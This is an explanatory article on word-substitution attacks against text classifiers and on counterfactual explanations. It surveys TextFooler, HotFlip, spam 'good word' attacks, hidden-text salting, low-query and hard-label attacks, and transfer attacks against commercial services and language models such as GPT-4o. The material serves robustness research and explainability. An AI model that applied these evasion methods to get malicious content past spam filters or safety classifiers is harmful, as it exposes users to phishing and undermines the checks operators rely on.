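# Word substitution attacks on text classifiers and counterfactual explanations

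## What does it mean to flip a text classifier's label by changing words?

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels. A sentiment classifier labels reviews positive or negative, a topic classifier sorts news stories into sport, business or politics, and a spam filter separates unwanted email from the rest. Changing one or two words can change the label, and two groups of researchers look for such changes. Security researchers want to know how someone could get past a classifier. In a word substitution attack, the attacker swaps words so that the classifier makes a mistake that a careful human reader would not. Explainability researchers, who try to make models' decisions understandable to people, want to know what a decision depended on. One way to find out is to look for a small edit that reverses the decision, and they call the edited text a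 counterfactual explanation.

### From words to a label

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook, set out one of the simplest classifiers. It starts from features of the text, such as how often certain words occur. Training on texts that people have labelled by hand gives every feature a weight, a number that is positive if the feature counts as evidence for a label and negative if it counts against. To classify a new text, the model multiplies each feature value by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias:

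z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sum z is the score, or logit. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. The text gets the positive label if that probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when z exceeds 0, so the *decision boundary* is z = 0. A classifier with more than two labels computes a score for each and picks the highest. For a news story, the boundary between business and politics is where those two scores are equal.

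The textbook's example is a mixed film review of 66 words and punctuation marks, represented by six features. Three of its words are on a list of positive words (weight 2.5 each) and two are on a list of negative words (weight −5.0 each). With the other four features and the bias, the score is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. If someone replaced "great" with a word of praise that isn't on the positive list, the count of positive words would fall from three to two and the score would fall by 2.5 to −1.667. The review would then be classified as negative, though the opinion it expresses would be the same.

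Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their own features. The software splits the text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Words used in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. Many layers of computation then combine these lists, and the last layer computes a score for each label much as above. However, a word no longer has a fixed weight. "Long" may count against a film but in favour of a battery, and how much it counted in a given sentence can't be read directly from the network. Researchers therefore estimate the word's effect with an *importance score*, commonly by deleting the word and measuring how far the label's score drops.

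### One sentence and five edits

A linear classifier is enough to show what can happen when a word changes. The one used here has a bias of 0 and labels a text positive if its score exceeds 0. For the text "A long film with a superb cast", its invented weights are −0.5 for "long", +0.1 for "film", +1.6 for "superb", and 0 for the remaining words. The text scores 1.2, so the classifier correctly labels it positive. The following examples change one word at a time.

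| Edit | Weight of the new word | New score | Classifier's label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb → dreadful | −1.9 | −2.3 | negative | negative |
| superb → splendid | +0.3 | −0.1 | negative | positive |
| superb → excellent | +1.5 | 1.1 | positive | positive |
| superb → laughable | +0.9 | 0.5 | positive | negative |
| film → sequel | −1.2 | −0.1 | negative | positive |

The *true label* is the one careful human readers would give the text. A *flip* is a change in the classifier's label caused by an edit. Swapping one word for another changes the score by the difference between their weights, so an edit must lower this sentence's score by at least 1.2 to flip its label. Replacing "superb" with any word whose weight is 0.4 or less is enough. "Splendid" would flip the label and "laughable" would not. Those weights don't match what the words mean, but a trained model could learn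 them, for example if few reviewers in the training data wrote "splendid" and many who wrote "laughable" were praising comedies.

Two questions sort the edits: whether the classifier's label changed, and whether the true label did.

| | True label changes | True label stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier's label changes** | Counterfactual with a changed true label: superb → dreadful | Adversarial example: superb → splendid, film → sequel |
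| **Classifier's label stays** | Missed change: superb → laughable | Harmless edit: superb → excellent |

An *adversarial example* is an edited text, close to the original, whose true label the classifier now gets wrong. A *missed change* is an edit that changes the true label but not the classifier's label. A *counterfactual explanation* is a minimally edited text that the classifier labels differently from the original, shown to someone to explain the original decision. The edit may or may not change the true label, so all three flips in the top row could serve as counterfactual explanations, including the two that are adversarial examples.

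Replacing "film" with "sequel" is the difficult case. The words are not synonyms, and the edited sentence makes a claim that the original did not. But a reader would still call the sentence favourable, so the new sentiment label is a mistake. An attacker who allowed only synonyms would never find this edit. It would be useful to a developer looking for an explanation, because it shows that the classifier treats "sequel" as a negative word, which should not decide whether this review is favourable.

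*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) defines the same division formally. Here f is the classifier, O is an imagined oracle that always gives the true label, and x is a text that f labels correctly. (If the original label is wrong, a flip may correct it, and the table no longer applies.) An edited text x′ from a permitted set is a "fickle" adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x) while O(x′) = O(x). It is an "obstinate" one, the missed change, if f(x′) = f(x) while O(x′) ≠ O(x). Most of the literature uses "adversarial example" on its own to mean only the fickle kind.

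Both kinds occur in real models. Chen and colleagues tested a neural network trained to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Given two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems, it labelled them duplicates with 92.2% confidence. Changing "digital" to "digitized" in one question flipped the label to non-duplicate, with 92.3% confidence. Changing "difference" to "sameness" reverses the question, but the network still labelled the pair duplicates, and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

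No such oracle exists, and this is the main practical problem with the table. A program can check whether the classifier's label changed, but only people can settle whether the true label did. Dictionaries can't reliably replace their judgment. Chen and colleagues point out that "race" and "competition" are synonyms, yet swapping them changes the meaning of "the whole race of human kind". Replacing a word with its antonym also leaves the true label unchanged if the word is irrelevant to the task. The classifier draws one boundary through the space of possible texts and readers draw another, and the classifier's mistakes lie between the two. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) recounts that Gardner and colleagues argued for using edits that change the true label as tests because they help locate the readers' boundary.

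### What a search needs

It is easy to try five edits by hand, but if each of the seven words in the film sentence had fifty possible replacements, there would be 350 single-word edits and about 900 billion edited sentences with any number of words changed. Attackers and explainers therefore both need a search, and researchers in the two fields use overlapping terms for its parts.

A word's *candidate set* is the set of words that a search may replace it with. These can come from a thesaurus, from words with nearby embeddings, or from a *masked language model*, a model trained to guess a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes BERT as the most widely used one. Such a model proposes words that fit the gap, but they can reverse the meaning, since "dreadful" fits before "cast" as well as "splendid" does. Attackers therefore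 add a *meaning constraint*, a rule meant to keep the true label fixed, such as requiring the same part of speech or a minimum similarity between the old sentence and the new one. The rule stands in for the missing oracle and can be wrong.

How quickly a search succeeds depends on what the searcher can see. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines *white-box* access as access to a network's architecture, parameters and gradients. With it, the searcher can calculate which changes should move the score most. With *black-box* access, the searcher can only submit texts and look at the outputs. Work on text often distinguishes black-box access that returns scores from *hard-label* access, which returns only the final label. In the film example, swapping "superb" for "excellent" lowers the score from 1.2 to 1.1, which gives a searcher who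 can see scores a small hint. A hard-label searcher sees only "positive" again and learns almost nothing.

To compare methods, researchers report the *flip rate*, the share of inputs whose label a method flips. Attack papers call it attack success rate, and explanation papers call it validity or label flip score. Accuracy can miss flips because edits that break right answers may be offset by edits that correct wrong ones. In *perturber* (2026), a study of small edits to multiple-choice questions for language models, swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers per model but left each model's net accuracy almost unchanged. Researchers also measure the quality of the edit by its *sparsity*, which is how few words it changes, and its *plausibility*, which is how natural the result reads. They often approximate plausibility by *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model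 predicts a text. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text.

*Certified robustness* is a proof that no substitution in a stated set can flip the label of a given text, so no search over that set can succeed. For the film classifier, one can prove this by adding the lowest weight available for each word and checking that the total still exceeds 0. If "excellent" is the only permitted substitute for "superb" and no other word may change, the lowest total is 1.1 and the label is safe. If "splendid" is also permitted, the lowest total is −0.1 and the label can flip, so the certificate holds only for the smaller set.

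### Good words in bad email

Attacks on text classifiers originated partly in spam. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind in the early 2000s, estimates for each word how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. It uses the logarithms of these ratios as weights, adds them up, and compares the total with a threshold, as in the film example but with spam in place of praise. A spammer who needs to keep words typical of spam can add words typical of legitimate mail until the total drops below the threshold. This *good word attack* inserts words, whereas later attacks substitute them, but it exploits the same sum.

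John Graham-Cumming, who worked on a filter called POPFile, presented two ways of getting spam past a filter by adding words at a conference at MIT in 2004. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second put a remote image in each message to detect whether it had arrived, and used the results to train a second Bayesian filter on which added words had helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this filter had found a small set of words that would get a spam message past the user's filter. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) called the second attack effective but impractical, because a mail program can stop it by blocking remote images.

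A personal filter has one natural protection: spammers do not know the names and work terms that mark one recipient's mail as legitimate. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied filters without this protection. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (a form of logistic regression) on 500,000 messages labelled by many Hotmail users, then measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better, and the best lists needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. These figures slightly overstate the attack's strength, because the two lists came from different source texts and a spammer without feedback could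 not have known which to use. The source that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other.

When the attacker could send test messages, the numbers fell to 29 and 9 words, but this took more than 60,000 queries. The method first altered a message one word at a time until it had two versions that differed in a single word and received opposite labels. Lowd and Meek used this one-word flip to test other words. If adding a word to the barely-spam version changed its label to legitimate, the word was a good one. A companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, assigns a penalty to each unit of change in a message, so evading the filter means finding an edit with a low total penalty that still crosses the boundary.

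The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter on ordinary mail, but fewer words were needed to fool it because training had given some words very large weights. Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the strongest attack cut the amount of blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on altered messages, the loss almost disappeared. But the test reused the word lists that the filters had just seen, so the result depends on the assumption that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Lowd and Meek admitted that this assumption was partly a hope.

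Spammers still use this method. Barracuda, an email security company, reported in July 2026 that more than a million phishing emails since April had carried hidden padding of this sort (*Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million…*, 2026). The visible message offers expiring rewards or gift cards. The email also contains random stories, chat or project notes, full of words like "puppy", "rhythm" and "book", which styling instructions make invisible to the recipient. The industry calls this *text salting*. Barracuda reports that it now works against language models as well as word-counting filters, because a language model often processes an email's raw source with no indication of which parts a person would see. Barracuda sells protection against these attacks, and it counted the emails it detected but gave no figure for how many got past filters. Cisco Talos,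 Cisco's threat research group, also monitored hidden text for more than a year from March 2024 and found it far more often in spam and other malicious email than in legitimate messages (*Too salty to handle*).

Salting also lets the attacker ignore meaning, because the recipient never sees the added words and so the true label cannot change. An attacker who swaps visible words has to preserve enough of the text's meaning to keep the true label the same.

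### Removing words to explain

Explaining a classifier's label by changing words grew out of a problem in online advertising. Advertisers did not want their ads to appear beside pornography or hate speech, so classifiers screened web pages for them. When a classifier blocked a page, its publisher might want to know why, and so might the managers and developers responsible for the system. A list of weights was too long to explain the decision, because the vocabulary ran from tens of thousands of words to millions. In 2014, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, by Martens and Provost, proposed explaining the label with a set of words from the document such that removing all of them changes the label, but removing only some of them does not. Martens and Provost found these sets with a heuristic search guided by the classifier's score.

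In the film sentence, the only such set is "superb". Removing it lowers the score to −0.4, while removing any combination of the other words leaves the score above 0. Real explanations were longer, often about a dozen words. For one page labelled as adult content, the set had six words, including "enter", "adult" and "welcome". Martens and Provost explained the unexpected "welcome" by noting that adult sites often open with a notice that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

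Removing words suits tasks with a default label. Martens and Provost built their method around the fact that a web page without any sign of adult content is an ordinary page. Sentiment has no such default, and a review does not become negative just by losing its only word of praise. Showing what a negative version would look like requires putting another word in.

A broader definition came from law and ethics. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted people to be able to understand, contest and perhaps change automated decisions about them without studying the model. In their standard example, a loan applicant learns that the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have approved it at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation states which values led to a score and which other values, with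 everything else constant, would have led to a different one, ideally with the smallest possible change. Wachter and colleagues named Martens and Provost's work as the closest earlier research in machine learning, but observed that it only allowed removing words and did not extend easily to adding them or to quantities such as income. In a section on adversarial changes to images, they described the smallest change that alters an image's label as essentially a counterfactual under another name.

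Wachter and colleagues took this idea from the philosophy of knowledge. On their account, a fact q explains someone's belief p if the person would not believe p were q false. Such a statement describes only the believer, and they stress that the belief need not match reality. If a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust. By the same standard, "the label would have been negative if the word had been 'splendid'" is a good explanation of the film classifier, even if it is a poor remark about films.

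## How does an attack find the words to change?

To replace "superb" with "splendid" in a real review, a program must find which word to change and what to replace it with, out of billions of possible edits. Researchers have published many such programs since 2017, and most recombine the same few parts. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) splits 16 published attacks into four parts each and rebuilds them in an open-source library of the same name.

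The *goal function* determines whether an edited text counts as a success and measures how close an unsuccessful one came. Most attacks on classifiers count any wrong label as a success, so they measure closeness by the correct label's score, where lower is better. The *transformation* generates possible edits. In a word substitution attack, it supplies each word's candidate set. *Constraints* reject some of these edits. They include the meaning constraints and simpler limits, such as a maximum share of changed words. The *search method* determines which of the remaining edits to try, and in what order.

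The seven word-level attacks below have the same goal, which is to make the classifier give any wrong label, but they differ in the other three parts. None of them changes *stop words*, which are common function words such as "the" and "with".

| Attack | Source of candidate words | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Embedding tuned for synonyms | Word and sentence similarity, same part of speech | Greedy, words ranked first |
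| PWWS | WordNet, a lexical database | None beyond stop words | Greedy, words ranked first |
| BAE | BERT's guesses for the gap | Sentence similarity, same part of speech | Greedy, words ranked first |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses, including word pieces | Sentence similarity, limit on changed words | Greedy, words ranked first |
| HotFlip (word version) | Whole vocabulary, sorted by gradient | Word similarity, same part of speech, limit on changed words | Beam |
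| Genetic attack | Embedding tuned for synonyms | Word similarity, perplexity, limit on changed words | Genetic algorithm |
| Particle swarm attack | HowNet, a database of units of meaning | None beyond stop words | Particle swarm |

A researcher can replace one part of an attack and keep the rest. For example, giving TextFooler a new goal function turns it into an attack on translation systems. Researchers have also reused attack programs to produce explanations.

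### TextFooler on one sentence

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which researchers still use as a benchmark for newer attacks. It needs black-box access with scores, in this case probabilities, and works as follows.

1. Delete each word in turn, submit the shortened text, and record how far the probability of the current label falls. This drop is the word's importance score.
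2. Sort the words by importance and remove the stop words from the list.
3. For the word at the top, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in the embedding, ignoring any whose cosine similarity to the word is below 0.7.
4. Discard neighbours with a different part of speech. Put each of the others into the sentence, and discard it if the new sentence is too unlike the old one.
5. If any surviving candidate flips the label, return the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the probability most and go on to the next word.

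Ordinary embeddings place words near each other if they occur in similar contexts, which often brings antonyms together. For step 3, TextFooler therefore uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. For step 4, it uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a whole sentence into a vector, and compares the two vectors.

Written as a formula, the importance of a word w is

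I(w) = P(label | text) − P(label | text without w)

If deleting the word w alone flips the label, the program also adds the rise in the new label's probability to w's score, which moves w further up the list.

The invented film classifier gives "A long film with a superb cast" a score of 1.2, or a probability of 0.77 that the text is positive. Removing "superb" lowers the score to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40. This flips the label to negative, so the program adds the fall of 0.37 for "positive" to the equal rise for "negative", which gives "superb" an importance of 0.73. "Film" gets 0.02, "cast" gets 0, and "long" gets −0.08 because removing it raises the probability of "positive".

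Suppose the candidates for "superb" are "excellent" and "splendid", and both pass the filters. "Excellent" lowers the score to 1.1 and leaves the label positive. "Splendid" lowers it to −0.1, so TextFooler returns "A long film with a splendid cast". The attack uses ten queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions (the program scores stop words before it removes them) and two for the candidates.

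If "excellent" had been the only candidate, the program would have kept it, since it lowers the score a little, and moved on to "film". A synonym embedding would be unlikely to offer "sequel" as a replacement for "film", but if a looser candidate set included it, the score would fall from 1.1 to −0.2 and the label would flip. The program would then return "A long sequel with a excellent cast", which has two changed words and an "a" that should be "an", although changing only "film" to "sequel" in the original sentence is enough to flip the label.

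The program tries "film" so late because deletion measures what a word contributes now, which for "film" is only 0.1. It gives no information about the weight of −1.2 that "sequel" would bring in. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, avoid this by scoring each word by its best replacement:

S(w) = the largest drop in P(label) over all candidates for w

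"Superb" and "film" tie by this measure, because replacing "superb" with "splendid" lowers the classifier's score by 1.3, and so does replacing "film" with "sequel". But the measure requires a query for every candidate replacement of every word, while deletion requires one query per word.

Deletion has a second weakness in neural networks, where a word's effect depends on its neighbours. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEP-Attack* that removing a word changes the context and so distorts the estimate of its importance. Still, a rough ranking works much better than random order. With the ranking, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, but only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues had it change the same share of words in random order.

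### Estimating every swap from one gradient

An attacker with white-box access can do without the deletions. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced a gradient method for classifiers that process text character by character, and *OutFlip* (2021) gives the version for words. It starts from the *loss*, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The gradient g of the loss at a word's position gives the direction in which moving that word's embedding would raise the loss fastest. The estimated effect of a swap is then

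change in loss ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two words. One run of the network forwards and one backwards give g for every position. After that, each possible swap costs only a multiplication of two short lists of numbers, so the program can rank the whole vocabulary at every position without running the network again. It picks the swap with the largest estimated rise among those that keep the part of speech and stay above a minimum word similarity.

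For a linear classifier, the same estimate applied to the score is exact. If we treat each word's weight in the film classifier as a one-dimensional embedding, the gradient of the score is 1 at every position. The estimated change for "superb" → "splendid" is 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3, which is also the true change. For "film" → "sequel" it is −1.2 − 0.1 = −1.3, so the attack no longer has to try "superb" first. The estimate is less accurate for the loss, which is a curved function of the score. It predicts that "splendid" will raise the loss by 0.30, but the true increase is 0.48. It still ranks the candidates correctly, because the loss always rises when the score falls.

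In BERT the score is also curved. A gradient describes the effect of a very small step, but the distance between two words' embeddings is not small, and the layers between the embedding and the label can respond differently along the way than they did at the start. Changing one word also changes the gradients at all the other positions, because each layer mixes information from the whole sentence, so the estimates for two swaps can't just be added up. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes how *HotFlip* deals with this by using *beam search*, which keeps several promising edited texts at once and extends each of them to look for changes that work together.

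### Where the candidates come from

WordNet, which PWWS uses, groups words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense. HowNet, which the particle swarm attack uses, breaks meanings into small units, and two words with the same units can replace each other. Both databases list words without regard to the sentence being changed, so a replacement may not fit. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a review that begins "A good film with a solid pedigree", in which PWWS changed "good" to "commodity" and, later in the sentence, "behind" to "bum". The words in each pair share a sense only when the original word is a noun.

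Some attacks find replacements with a masked language model, which takes the rest of the sentence into account. BAE hides a word and uses BERT to propose others. BERT-Attack leaves the word visible, which should keep BERT's proposals closer to its meaning, and it can also assemble a replacement from word pieces. CLARE uses a masked language model too, and Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) write in *OASIS* that it allows a richer set of edits than plain substitution. The proposals can still change the meaning. For example, on the same review BERT-Attack turned "film" into "positive" and "camera" into "canvas".

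An attack's flip rate is hard to interpret without its meaning constraints, because it depends heavily on how strict they are. TextAttack's version of BAE requires a sentence similarity of about 0.94, measured in a window of 15 words around the change. Its version of BERT-Attack requires only 0.2 over the whole text and may change up to 40% of the words. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) tested both attacks against a BERT sentiment classifier on IMDb film reviews. BAE flipped 55.3% of the reviews and BERT-Attack flipped 99.6%. Both attacks take their candidates from the same kind of model and search greedily, so the looser constraint probably accounts for much of the difference.

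### Greedy and broader searches

TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack search *greedily*, changing one word at a time and never revisiting a change. A fuller greedy search tries every candidate at every position before each change. Beam search does this for each of the b best texts found so far, and is the same as the fuller greedy search when b = 1.

Greedy search comes with a guarantee if changing more words brings diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the largest drop in the label's score that an attacker can get by changing only words in the set S. The function f is *submodular* if adding a given word to S never gains more after S has grown. In that case, a search that adds the word with the largest gain at each of k steps achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best drop possible with k words.

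The proof uses the gap between the drop achieved so far and the best possible drop. If returns diminish, then at any point in the search the separate gains of the k words in the best solution add up to at least this gap, so one of them alone would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is always less than 1/e.

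For the film classifier, f is a sum over words, so greedy search finds the best edit exactly if it ranks words by their best replacement. Neural networks can break the condition. Suppose a network labels a review positive if it contains at least one clear word of praise. In "a superb and brilliant cast", changing either adjective alone has no effect, but changing both flips the label. The second change therefore gains more once the first has been made. Deletion ranking would give both words an importance of zero. Even where the condition holds, 63% of the best possible drop may not be enough to cross the boundary. The attacks in the table also fall short of the search in the theorem, because they rank words by a shortcut and lock in each replacement.

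Genetic and particle swarm searches can reconsider earlier choices. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of edited texts, 60 of them in TextAttack's version. It combines pairs of texts by taking each word from one or the other, makes occasional random changes, and favours the texts that have lowered the correct label's score most. In a particle swarm, each edited text moves through the space of possible texts at an adjustable speed, towards the best ones found so far.

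These searches are slow. On IMDb reviews, Zhao and colleagues measured 2,477 seconds per text for the genetic attack and 1,495 for the particle swarm. Their own program, TAMPERS, took 98 seconds. It first runs a greedy attack to find a small set of words sufficient for a flip. Then it restores the original words one by one, starting with the least important, and after each restoration it runs a small genetic search for new replacements at the positions still changed. Against BERT, TAMPERS and TextFooler both flipped more than 99% of the reviews, but TAMPERS changed 2.3% of the words in a review on average and TextFooler changed 8.7%, so a greedy attack evidently changes many words unnecessarily.

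### What TextFooler did to BERT

In 2019 BERT was new, and there was almost no work on attacking it. Jin and colleagues trained it and two older kinds of network on five classification tasks and ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each. The results for BERT were these:

| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
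| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News (four news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The older networks did even worse. Changing 3.5% of the words reduced the accuracy of one of them, a convolutional network, to 0% on IMDb. Against a recurrent network on the same dataset, TextFooler flipped the labels of 99.7% of the reviews by changing 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack flipped 97.0% by changing 14.7%.

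The attacks usually change several words, about three in a sentence from a film review and nine in a news item, so topic classification was harder to attack than the final accuracy suggests. On the fake news task, TextFooler easily made the classifier label a real article as fake, but found the reverse much harder. Without the sentence similarity check, BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 6.2% and the attack needed 131 queries instead of 166, but the program accepted replacements such as "mise" for "place".

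Texts that fooled one network often failed to fool another. The other two networks still correctly labelled about 85% of the IMDb reviews that fooled BERT. This may be because TextFooler stops editing as soon as the predicted label changes, so the text has only just crossed the decision boundary of the network it was attacking, and other networks have different boundaries.

### Fewer queries

TextFooler's 1,134 queries per review pose little problem in a laboratory, but a commercial service may charge for each one, and its operator may notice an account that submits a thousand versions of one text. Much of the work since 2020 has therefore tried to reduce the number of queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports that deleting one word at a time is still among the most common ways to choose which words to change, and looks for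 ways to use fewer queries in this step.

Enhos and colleagues moved most of the search to a time before the attack. They took the 200 most frequent words in IMDb reviews, leaving out stop words and names, and attacked 100 reviews containing each of them with a modified TextFooler. They recorded every substitution that had helped to flip a label and scored it by four measures:

- how much it lowered the model's confidence in the true label
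- how much it contributed according to an adapted version of LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one text
- how often it had flipped a label when the attack used it
- how much it reduced the similarity to the original text, which counts against it.

The result is two dictionaries of substitutions, one for turning positive reviews negative and one for the reverse. They overlapped by only about 5%. For example, replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" turns positive reviews negative, but replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" has little effect on a negative one. To attack a new review, the program gets its label, opens the matching dictionary, and applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label flips or it has made 30 substitutions. If the label flips, the program tries undoing each change and keeps only those needed for the flip.

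In a test on 1,000 IMDb reviews, the dictionary attack flipped BERT's classification of 99.7% of them, using an average of 27.5 queries per review. The best earlier method in the comparison needed 39 queries, PWWS needed 1,439, and the particle swarm attack needed more than 104,000.

The figure of 27.5 queries leaves out the preparation, which ran against the target model itself, and the program had also adjusted its scores in 2,000 earlier attacks. Another test is closer to the situation of an attacker who has never had access to the target. In that test, Enhos and colleagues built the dictionary from a similar model and made no such adjustments. The attack then needed 31.2 queries and flipped 97.7%, which is nearly as good. But this test covers only one task with two labels, and the best substitutions differed between BERT and the older kinds of network.

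Query counts also vary between papers. Enhos and colleagues report 107 queries for TextFooler against BERT on IMDb, a tenth of Jin and colleagues' figure for the same model and dataset. The deletions alone take one query per word, and an average review has 215 words, so either the reviews in the newer test were shorter or the count omits some queries. The ranking of methods within one paper is more reliable than any single count.

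### Only the label

Many services return a label without a probability. Deletion ranking then cannot rank most words, because deleting one word usually leaves the label unchanged. In the film sentence, a hard-label attacker would learn that "superb" matters but nothing about the other words.

Most hard-label attacks therefore work backwards. They replace random words with synonyms until the label flips, which gives a bad but successful edit, and then improve it by restoring original words and choosing closer synonyms while the label stays flipped. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that the usual improvement step is too greedy, since it settles one position after another and never reopens them. LBA instead takes a random walk among edited texts. At each step it picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes another synonym there. Before it spends a query, it rates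 the proposal x′ by

π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x)

Q measures quality: few changed words, high similarity to the original text x, no new grammatical errors and low perplexity. The program can calculate all of this without querying the target classifier. A is larger for positions that were often changed in earlier successful flips, so it gradually serves the purpose that importance scores serve when probabilities are available. A proposal that compares well with the current text is likely to be accepted, and LBA sends only accepted proposals to the classifier. Weaker proposals are occasionally accepted too, which allows the walk to leave a dead end.

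Guo and colleagues tested LBA on 500 texts from each of four datasets, with three query budgets per dataset. The table below shows the results against BERT under the smallest budgets. The last column gives the lowest share of changed words among four earlier hard-label attacks.

| Dataset | Queries allowed | Flip rate | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by the best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
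| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| AG's News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| IMDb | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |

All five hard-label attacks have the same flip rate because they started with the same random substitutions, which had already flipped the label. LBA improves on the others by using the remaining queries to reach a smaller edit. TextFooler had access to probabilities but flipped only 13.7% of the MR sentences within 50 queries, because it uses so many of them to rank words before changing any. Guo and colleagues also attacked three language models used as classifiers. With 50 queries, LBA flipped 71.7% of GPT-4o's labels on MR, but it needed to change 19.8% of the words.

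Chen, Xiao and Liang observed that different hard-label attacks succeed on different texts, so an attacker could run several in turn. Their program, OASIS, searches for the best sequence of three out of seven attacks. There are only 210 such sequences, so its evolutionary algorithm could have tried every one. Using 100 MR reviews with BERT as the classifier, they chose HQAAttack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker, and applied this sequence unchanged to four other datasets and five other models. Each attack in the sequence starts again from the original text and uses what remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. An edit counts only if it changes at most 10% of the words and keeps a sentence similarity of at least 0.9.

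Combining attacks in sequence, as OASIS does, brings a real but mostly small gain. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, OASIS flipped 44.8% of the texts in SST-2 (short film reviews), compared with 43.8% for HQAAttack alone. The figures were 36.8% and 32.5% in AG's News, 61.2% and 55.6% in Yahoo (ten topics), and 75.1% and 73.9% in Yelp. Against versions of the language model Qwen2.5 trained for each task, OASIS beat its best rival by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points.

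The limits on the edits mattered more than the choice of attack. In Guo and colleagues' tests, HQAAttack flipped 87.7% of the AG's News texts with 300 queries, changing 14.9% of the words on average. In the OASIS tests, it flipped 32.5% with more than three times as many queries. The two sets of tests targeted different models, but a 10% limit on changed words would have ruled out many of the edits behind the 87.7% figure.

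### Practising on other models

An attacker can use even fewer queries by developing the edits on substitute models and sending only the finished texts to the target. The earlier finding that TextFooler's edits transfer poorly suggests that these texts may not fool the target, but Liu and colleagues' SEP-Attack makes success more likely in three ways.

First, the attack targets four substitute classifiers at once and varies the weight given to each. Second, it keeps lowering the substitutes' combined confidence in the true label even after their predicted label changes. It changes more words than the final limit allows, then undoes the least useful changes until the text is back within the limit. This reduces the harm from a poor importance ranking. Third, it tests how fragile each finished text is by swapping a few of the changed words for close synonyms. If the substitutes' confidence in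 the true label stays low, the text probably lies well inside the region they mislabel, and the target is more likely to mislabel it too. The attacker sends the ten best texts to the target, and the attack succeeds if any of them gets a wrong label.

Liu and colleagues compared SEP-Attack, using these ten queries, with six attacks that query the target directly and were allowed 100. On 500 texts per dataset with BERT as the target, SEP-Attack flipped 70.2% on MR (against 63.1% for the best direct attack), 58.8% on AG's News (40.5%), 93.0% on Yelp (45.9%) and 99.1% on IMDb (45.4%). The short texts give a fairer comparison, because a limit of 100 queries is especially hard on direct attacks when the texts are long. TextFooler flipped only 7.1% of the IMDb reviews. These average 215 words, so it would usually run out of queries before it had finished ranking the words.

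SEP-Attack also worked on commercial sentiment services whose models the attackers had never seen. On 100 Yelp reviews, it flipped 75.3% of Google Cloud's labels, compared with 37.1% for the best direct attack, and 64.1% of Alibaba Cloud's, compared with 59.8%. Three older language models were harder to fool on news topics than on sentiment. For GPT-3.5, the flip rate was 32.3% on AG's News and 64.4% on Yelp.

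## How does a counterfactual explanation find the words to change?

Programs that produce counterfactual explanations search the same space of edited texts as attack programs, but they don't have to preserve the original meaning, because the true label may change. The edit must still be small and the result must read like a real text, or the person who asked for the explanation will learn little from it.

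### The closest text with another label

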